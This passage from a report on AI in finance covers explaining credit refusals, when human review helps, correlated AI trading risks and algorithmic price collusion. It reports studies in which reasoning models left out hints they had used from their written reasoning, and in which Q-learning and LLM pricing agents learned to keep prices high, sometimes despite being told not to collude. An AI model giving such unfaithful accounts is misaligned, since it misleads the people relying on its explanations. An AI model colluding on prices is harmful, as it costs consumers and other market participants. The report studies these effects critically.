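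These experiments show that deception is possible, not that lenders practise it. Even without deception, a lender can choose whichever legitimate explanation method gives the most convenient reason. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations a weak safeguard when the firm and the affected person have opposing interests. A regulator could narrow the choice by fixing the reference group in advance, or supervisors could run their own tests. The Financial Stability Board describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently.

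Test results from consumer lending are more favourable. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with the research group FinRegLab, Blattner, Stark and Spiess (2022) evaluated explanation tools from seven technology companies alongside open-source ones. Some tools reliably identified features that drove refusals, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. A lender can therefore produce useful reasons from a complex model if it tests the explanation tool as carefully as the model.

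Large language models add a newer problem, because they can write a fluent reason that had little to do with the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions had nothing to do with credit. Still, a lender should not send applicants a language model's own account of a refusal without checking it against the variables that changed the score. For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board recommends logs that let people trace each step and each tool the agent used, though such logs are better evidence of what the agent did than of why.

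### Do explanations help the people who get them?

An accurate explanation may be of little use to the person who receives it. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an online FCA experiment in which participants saw different explanations of AI-assisted credit decisions and tried to judge whether something had gone wrong. The type of explanation affected how well they did, and extra information did not always help. An applicant in a real dispute has more at stake and can ask for advice, but the result is a good reason for lenders to test their letters on ordinary people before sending them.

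More transparency can also make a model harder for people to oversee. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

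There is much less evidence on what happens after a refusal. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, a lender could randomly assign refused applicants different kinds of explanation letter, then compare how many found errors, won a reversal or got credit within a year. Asking applicants whether the letter was clear would not show whether it helped them.

### Should lenders use simpler models?

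In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that rather than explain a black box, firms should use an interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, that people can follow directly. An explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, she reasons, because if it always matched the model, the firm could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten.

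This criticism fits some methods better than others. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model, and that approximation can be wrong. In the Shapley example above, all the scores came from the model itself, but two reasonable references gave different answers. The scorecard had the same problem. With a simpler model, the lender must still decide what counts as the main reason, but anyone can see how the lender made that choice.

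Rudin also disputes that simple models are much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, as in credit files. Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Her team entered a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box from data on home-equity borrowers and then explain it. Rudin and Radin (2019) recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that the team instead submitted an interpretable model about as accurate as the black boxes.

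One competition isn't enough evidence to decide this for all lenders. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* and found that several complex ones predicted better than logistic regression, the industry's usual simple method. If a complex model makes the right decision for just one more applicant in every hundred, a lender with 100,000 applicants gets 1,000 more decisions right. The simpler model would have denied some of those applicants loans they could repay and approved others for loans they couldn't repay.

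These gains may not be shared evenly. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that machine learning predicted US mortgage defaults better than standard models, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from it.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) offer a different reply to Rudin in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They show mathematically that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the best model is complex and the lender's interests don't differ too much from the regulator's. Auditing a complex model for a particular harm, such as racial disparities, can work better than banning complex models or requiring a general summary of how the model behaves. Their argument is strong for a supervisor, who can commission such an audit, but it helps an applicant less, because the applicant still needs to know why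 they were refused.

Rudin's proposals are less absolute than her title. One would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require firms that sell a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The Financial Stability Board similarly expects firms to consider a more explainable model when it performs about as well. Both positions imply that a lender should build a good simple model first and measure how much better the complex one performs. That comparison would be more useful to a supervisor than a general claim that AI is more accurate.

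### When a firm cannot explain its model well

In its draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board accepts less explainability where the stakes are lower. It contrasts certain kinds of fraud detection, where better predictions may justify an opaque model, with credit and insurance decisions, where the effect on customers may call for more explanation. This is sensible for an ordinary card payment, because a customer whose payment the bank has wrongly blocked mainly needs the bank to release it, and a detailed reason could help a real fraudster avoid the next block. But if the bank closes the customer's account because of the same fraud score, the customer may need a reason as much as someone refused a loan does.

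The Board advises firms not to rely on a single explanation method, and to combine two or more where appropriate. Agreement between the methods is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness. SHAP and LIME, for example, can both fail on a model built to recognise made-up applicants.

Where explanations remain limited, the Board recommends *compensating controls*. For a complex credit model, these might be:

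| Control | What the lender could do |
|---|---|
| Stricter limits on use | Let the model decide only loans below £5,000 |
| Challenger model | Score the same applicants with a simple scorecard and investigate large differences |
| Sensitivity and stress tests | Raise an applicant's debt in steps to check that the score never improves, and test the model on data from a recession |
| Stronger data governance | Trace each variable to its source and drop unreliable ones |
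| More validation | Test the model on applicants from other years and regions |
| More human oversight | Have staff examine a sample of refusals after launch |

If these controls can't reduce the risk to a level the firm is willing to accept, the Board expects the firm to consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. The final October text keeps this approach, according to DIGIT.

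Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. They found that few national authorities had issued specific guidance on model risk. Much existing guidance never mentions explainability but implies it by requiring firms to document, validate and review their models. Firms would struggle to do this for complex AI models, especially those from outside suppliers. They would let firms accept less explainability in return for better performance if the firms manage the risks. They suggest tighter restrictions on models that calculate a bank's capital requirement, such as allowing complex AI only for certain exposures, or setting a floor below which a model cannot reduce the requirement.

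This trade-off is easier to defend for a bank's own losses than for its treatment of applicants. The bank gains from better predictions and can hold more capital in case the model is wrong, but a refused applicant may gain nothing from the model's accuracy, and capital can't make up for a missing reason. A compensating control such as a challenger scorecard can't make up for it either. The scorecard may reassure the risk manager, but if the lender copies reasons from it into refusal letters, those letters may describe factors that the model that made the decision did not use. For consumer credit, a lender that can't extract accurate reasons from its complex model therefore needs a different model, however good its other controls are.

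## When does human review improve a decision?

A borrower who still thinks a refusal is wrong after reading the lender's reasons may want a person to review it, and EU law gives many borrowers that right. Whether human review makes decisions more accurate depends on which cases people review and how well they can tell wrong decisions from right ones.

### The right to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR bars firms from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

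The word "solely" seems to let firms avoid the rule, since a lender could have a clerk sign whatever the model recommends. The leading case is the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept its components and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

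The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a consumer's score, if that score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score. The CJEU also wanted borrowers to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have owed the borrower an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

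The judgment sets no threshold for when a score is "determining". If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, the score is probably determining, but it may not be if the bank refuses 60% after weighing other evidence. The remedy is also awkward for the borrower, since a person at the agency can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers the right to ask the lender for an explanation, put their own view, and request a review of both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision. Under Article 18, this right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the borrower about this right and how to use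 it. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer, who could be the employee who refused the loan.

Countries had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, though some were late. In October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its law.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, firms have needed one of the three exceptions only when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

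The European Commission's 2025 data omnibus, which is not yet law, would loosen the EU rule too. It would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Both changes make it easier to automate the original decision, so people would depend more on the review that follows.

### How review can add errors

Suppose a lender's model makes 100,000 decisions and 3% of them are wrong. Human reviewers check every decision and fix 40% of the errors, but they also change 2% of the correct decisions into wrong ones.

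That sounds like a good trade, but there are 97,000 correct decisions to spoil and only 3,000 errors to fix. The reviewers correct 1,200 errors and create 1,940. If the lender instead sends them only the 10,000 cases about which the model is least certain, and these contain 2,000 of the errors, the result is much better:

| | No review | Review of everything | Review of the 10,000 least certain cases |
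|---|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody reviews | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Correct decisions the reviewers spoil | 0 | 1,940 | 160 |
| Total errors | 3,000 | 3,740 | 2,360 |

Let *e* be the share of the reviewed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers fix, and *o* the share of correct decisions that they spoil. For each decision reviewed, they remove *ce* errors on average and add *o*(1 − *e*). Review therefore reduces errors only if *ce* > *o*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to

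*e* > *o* / (*c* + *o*).

Here the break-even rate is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. The lender's overall error rate of 3% is below that, but the error rate is 20% among the 10,000 uncertain cases and 1.1% among the other 90,000.

Blanket review is less likely to help as the model improves. If the model's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewers performed as before, reviewing everything would raise the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,580. Telling reviewers to intervene less does not solve this. Reviewers who fix 10% of errors (*c*) and spoil 0.5% of correct decisions (*o*) have the same break-even error rate, because that rate depends only on the ratio of *c* to *o*. Their reviews do less damage when the model's error rate is below break-even, but also less good when it is above.

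Counting errors also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the benefit of correcting an error were three times the harm of reversing a correct decision, the break-even rate would fall to about 1.6%, and reviewing every decision would be worthwhile. The firm and the people it affects may disagree about how much more one should count than the other, as they may about the threshold for blocking payments.

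Selecting cases by the model's uncertainty misses errors made with high confidence. For example, a credit file that contains somebody else's unpaid debts can lead to a very confident refusal. Often only the borrower can spot this, which is a good reason to let people request a review as well. The decisions people challenge may also be wrong more often than others. Platforms reversed about 30% of the moderation decisions that users challenged, and if reversals are even a rough guide to errors, that is far above the break-even rate in this example. But the option to request a review doesn't protect people who don't know about it or don't expect it to work.

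### What professionals do with AI advice

The example takes the reviewers' skill as given. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals in lending and hiring use advice from an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, which stood in for work, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" model left both inputs out.

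In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of these applicants. 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair model, and 477 had advice from the generic model. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers warned those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

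The warning made little difference, since professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. On their own, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men instead of women, and its advice also worked against Italians.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and on average those with advice earned no more than those without it. They overrode the model often, but not in the right cases. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and find that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

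The experiment is good evidence that having a person make the final choice does not remove a model's bias. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a bank would lose through overrides. The professionals chose between two strangers for a few euros, and could not see documents or speak to the applicants. The experiment may also overstate the models' advantage, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

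*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. But when classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

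The difference probably lies in who knew more to begin with. The people who were better at identifying birds were also better placed to judge when the AI was wrong. All these AI systems are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern matters more as models improve. A reviewer who predicts less well than the model can add little by looking at the same data, but may add a great deal by getting information the model lacks, for example by phoning the applicant's employer.

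### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EU AI Act requires firms to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness may not be sufficient.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training on AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group that received the errors averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for the other group. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but a loan officer who reads an AI-written summary of an application faces a similar risk, because the summary can be fluent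 and wrong.

Other experiments have found no such bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than identical advice from a human expert. In one study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. Public attention to the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, though the study could not test that.

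Reviewers can trust an AI system too much or too little, and how often they override it is not enough to tell good reviewers from bad ones. Reviewers who change 5% of decisions may be finding most of the errors or choosing cases almost at random.

Monitoring can also fail because watching a system that usually works is boring. The Parliament Magazine describes the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it properly, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A fraud analyst who watches a system make thousands of correct blocks has the same problem staying attentive.

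### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board advises that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. This advice omits time, which is often what a firm can most easily measure. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drawing on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. In their account, an effective overseer can change what happens, understands the situation well enough, has the self-control to act on that understanding, and has suitable intentions.

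*Ability* includes access to evidence that the model lacked. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances, but said they seldom learned how their decisions turned out. A loan officer who doesn't get that feedback can stay confident for years without improving. The fuller report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

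*Authority* means the reviewer can change the outcome without asking the team that owns the model. *Time* depends on how many cases the firm sends for review. If the lender in the example has 2,500 hours of staff time, its reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 uncertain cases or 90 seconds on each of the 100,000. The example is based on the generous assumption that they are equally accurate either way.

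*Incentive* is harder to get right. A loan officer who overrides the model to approve a loan may have to explain the decision if the borrower defaults, while one who follows the model and wrongly refuses a loan will probably never find out. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness and did not want to challenge the employer's guidelines. A firm that wants reviewers to correct discrimination therefore has to tell them to.

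Even a little extra work can make reviewers less careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This complicates another of the Joint Research Centre's recommendations, that overseers should be able to justify their overrides. Written reasons would help the firm find faults in the model, but if only overrides require them, agreeing becomes easier than overriding. Asking for one line of reasoning on every reviewed case would avoid that, but reviews would take longer.

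### Testing the reviewers

A firm can measure *c* by planting errors. It takes applications whose correct outcome it knows, inserts mistakes such as a misread salary or another person's debt, and mixes them with the reviewers' normal work. The share of planted errors that reviewers fix estimates *c*. Planting correct cases as well gives an estimate of *o*. Airports similarly use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them.

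Such a test needs many cases. Suppose reviewers fix 40 of 100 planted errors and spoil 20 of 1,000 correct decisions. Allowing for chance, the true *c* could plausibly be 30% to 50%, and the true *o* about 1% to 3%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 2% to 9%. A lender whose reviewed cases are wrong 20% of the time can act on that result, but a lender with a 5% error rate needs a larger test because 5% falls within that range.

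The test also has weaknesses that more cases won't fix. Reviewers may recognise artificial files or become more alert because errors are more common, so the planted errors should look real and remain rare. The firm must also remove the files before anyone acts on them. Most importantly, the test measures whether reviewers notice factual mistakes, but not whether they can predict who will repay. A lender could test that by randomly assigning some borderline applications to reviewers and others to the model, then comparing how the resulting loans perform. It would again have to lend to a few refused applicants to find wrong refusals.

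A cheaper safeguard is to have reviewers record their view of a sample of cases before they see the model's recommendation. If they almost always change their views to match it, the firm should find out whether they did so because of good evidence from the model or simply deferred to it.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he argues, such policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the developers and managers who chose the algorithm then escape responsibility.

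Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and democratic bodies would have to approve it. Green wrote about governments, but a lender can also use human oversight to excuse a flawed model. If it knows its model treats some applicants unfairly, promising that staff will catch the worst cases is a poor substitute for fixing the model.

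In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, but thinks institutions can plan for this, as democracies do with officials. For instance, they can make overseers justify their decisions and let others check them. Sterz and colleagues also think the effectiveness of oversight depends on conditions a firm can create. The Parliament Magazine's article, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for the Act to require tests of human oversight.

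These replies are closer to Green's position than they first appear, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green's position is persuasive when a firm is deciding whether to launch a system, because the firm should not rely on a safeguard it has never tested. It is much less persuasive as a reason to deny an individual a review. Taking away a borrower's right to correct a false debt would not make the lender improve its model, and it would remove one of the few ways the lender might learn about the fault.

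### Officials' doubts, and the case for keeping people involved

Financial authorities have become more sceptical of human approval as a general safeguard. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than human approval. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance the following month matched oversight to each system rather than making human approval the default.

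If a firm requires human approval for every decision, and an employee must approve 100,000 of them at 90 seconds each, the employee's signature is little evidence of who was responsible for a bad one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. The manager who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to hire had much more influence on the result.

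Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event in the autumn emphasised keeping a human in the loop, and asks how long that will last. The Berlin research institute HIIG, which studied lending as part of a project on human oversight, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The evidence best supports this position where reviewers can gather new facts. For example, a self-employed applicant whose income fell during an illness may look like a bad risk in the data, but a loan officer can ask whether they have gone back to work.

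Overall accountability also won't help that applicant, because no supervisor will reopen a single file in time for them to buy the house. To help in time, the lender needs a reviewer whom the applicant can reach before the house is sold and who has the power to approve the loan.

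## Can systems that look minor one by one do serious harm together?

Most classification schemes assess one application at a time. This works for harm from a single application, such as a faulty credit model, but misses harm that many systems cause together even though each passes its own test. Firms that share models or data may all act alike, automated traders may react to one another in a loop, and pricing systems may learn not to undercut each other.

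### When many firms act alike

Suppose 100 firms each hold a position whose value typically varies by £1 million a day, measured by its standard deviation. If the positions are independent, gains at some firms offset losses at others, and the total varies by only £10 million. If every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.5, the total varies by about £71 million. For *N* firms, each with standard deviation *σ* and pairwise correlation *ρ*, the total varies by

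*σ* × √(*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]).

An examiner who tests any one firm finds the same £1 million in both cases. The correlation matters as much as the size of the positions. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the total to £33 million, and halving every position would lower it to about £36 million.

The best-documented case of this kind predates modern AI. In August 2007, as Aldridge and Krawciw recount, at least one large quantitative fund had to sell its holdings quickly. The sales moved prices against many other funds that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection to the seller.

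Claims that AI caused more recent falls are weaker. Svetlova cites Andrew Lo of MIT, who blamed synchronised losses among AI models for the fall of 12% to 13% in major share indices on 16 March 2020. But investors were also reacting to the start of the pandemic. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) note that a senior IMF official suggested AI-driven strategies may have influenced the sell-off in Japan and the US on 5 August 2024. Many investors were abandoning trades financed with cheap yen at the time, which could explain much of the fall without AI.

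The other evidence comes from models. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, assume that AI-driven investors share some errors while human investors err independently, that AI systems retrain on prices their own predictions have influenced, and that people's skills fade as they rely on AI. The model multiplies losses in extreme events by 1 / (1 − *r*), where *r* rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback from prices. Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes those losses 18% to 54% larger.

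The model was calibrated on the quarterly holdings of 10,957 US institutional investors from 2013 to 2024. The estimate that about 70% of institutions use AI was based partly on how similar their holdings had become, but holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index investing. The range of 18% to 54% is therefore a projection from the model's assumptions, not a measurement of losses that AI has caused. The same caution applies to a simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw, which used entirely synthetic data. In that simulation, crowding raised the risk of two trading agents suffering heavy losses together from 39.2% to 79.3%.

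### When automated traders react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in just over half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts in futures on the S&P 500 share index that day and on the three days before. According to the official investigation they quote, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was programmed to target sales of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

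Under such a rule, an algorithm's own sales can cause it to sell faster. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract the algorithm sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it. The algorithm settles at about 990 sales a minute. If fast traders instead resell each of those contracts five times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it, total volume nearly doubles. The algorithm treats the resales as new demand, so its own sales also nearly double, to about 1,960 a minute.

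Kirilenko and colleagues classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These firms did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Even including slower market makers, the intermediaries' combined net holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the fund group wanted to sell. Shortly before prices hit bottom, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The fall spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

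This harm came from conventional automation rather than machine learning. The fund group bore some blame because it had chosen an algorithm that ignored price. But an examiner who looked only at the high-frequency traders would have found them behaving much as they did on a quiet day.

### When pricing systems learn not to undercut each other

Suppose two sellers each earn £100 a day at a high price and £60 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival might earn £150 for a day. If the rival then cuts its price too and both stay low for two days, the first seller has given up £80 to gain £50. Fast software makes undercutting even less attractive, because a rival that responds within an hour limits the extra profit to about £2.

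Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could discover this by itself. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. After each round it updates the relevant entry:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best value expected next).

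Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs sometimes tried random prices, but did so less often over time. They could see the previous round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

With two sellers, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. In one representative setting, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to high prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

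At typical settings, the programs' learning took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier.

#### What happened at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which studies German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

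Struggling fuel stations may be more likely to buy pricing software, which would distort a simple comparison of stations with and without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the software's effect. Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase in margins at about 15% in their summary of the work, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues found no increase in such places if even one station had not adopted it.

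This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station forecast demand. Stations in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not an increase. The study can't show whether the stations used the same software, and Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any firm involved.

#### How fragile is the collusion?

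Large language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs, but the result depends on which agents are in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. They made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
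|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that ordinary differences between firms would often weaken collusion, but in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that mixing AI models did not by itself reduce it. Lee tested 11 combinations of low-cost models from four companies in a simulated market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times. Sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion when all four used Claude, 72% when all used Gemini and 24% when all used DeepSeek. GPT sellers drifted to prices so high that they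 lost the gain. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models, and only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

Telling a model not to collude does not reliably prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction influenced GPT-5-mini. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while enforcement from outside the model did.

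#### Learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in a simulated securities market. Their Q-learning trading programs were given an asset's value and could profit by trading on it, but aggressive trading would reveal the information through the price. In calm markets where prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to hold back and to punish any that traded too aggressively. In noisier markets, they all held back by mistake, because a few unlucky losses had led them to abandon aggressive strategies for good. In both cases they earned more than they would have under competition, while the market became less liquid and prices less accurate.

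The simulation gave every trader the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues accept that a better algorithm could disrupt the kind of collusion that rests on a mistake, but they argue that no trader would want to start a race that leaves everyone with little profit. That argument is doubtful in a market where a new firm can enter with nothing to lose. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" where there is no agreement or intent. The objection matters to whether anyone broke the law, but other investors would get the same poor prices whatever the behaviour is called.

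### Remedies that act on the whole market

Pre-trade limits restrict one firm's orders, so they can't prevent a hundred small orders from arriving together. *Circuit breakers* pause trading for everyone. In the 2010 crash, the futures exchange automatically stopped trades for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. US share markets now halt for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, halt again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%.

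A pause can also backfire. China dropped its market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four days because investors appeared to rush to sell before the halt. Svetlova cites a related Financial Stability Board warning that confused firms may all use their kill switches at once, then wait for others to switch back on first. Circuit breakers also don't help when petrol prices are slightly too high every day.

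A *system-wide stress test* can reveal problems in how firms would respond to the same shock before one happens. The Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock and published the results in 2024. Some funds planned to borrow more than their banks planned to lend them. Testing each firm alone could have missed this mismatch. For AI trading, a supervisor could give the largest firms the same simulated price fall, collect the orders their models would send, calculate how those orders would move the price, and run the models again at the new price. If the second fall is much larger than the first, the models amplify shocks.

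*Limits on shared suppliers* would reduce the correlation itself. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 in the example above arises because all 100 firms use one supplier's model. Dividing the firms equally between two suppliers whose errors are independent would lower the total variation from £71 million to £50 million, and using ten such suppliers would lower it to £23 million. Real suppliers often train their models on the same data, so the benefit would be smaller.

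Existing rules don't go this far. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets authorities oversee technology suppliers that are critical to finance, and the authorities named the first 19 of these suppliers in November 2025. The act mainly addresses failures and cyberattacks, but a supplier can send every client the same bad forecast even when its service is running normally.

Incident reporting could help supervisors spot patterns. Gupta and colleagues point out that firms report trading failures to regulators confidentially, so public databases of AI incidents miss them. They propose a database that only regulators would fill in, covering AI-driven trades that move a price by more than 5% or volume by more than 20% from its 30-day average. It would leave out dates and times to protect firms, which is a serious drawback because nobody could tell whether ten incidents happened in the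 same minute or over ten years. A confidential version for supervisors could keep the times. So far, Gupta and colleagues have tested the idea only on 2,999 made-up incidents.

### The law on shared pricing software

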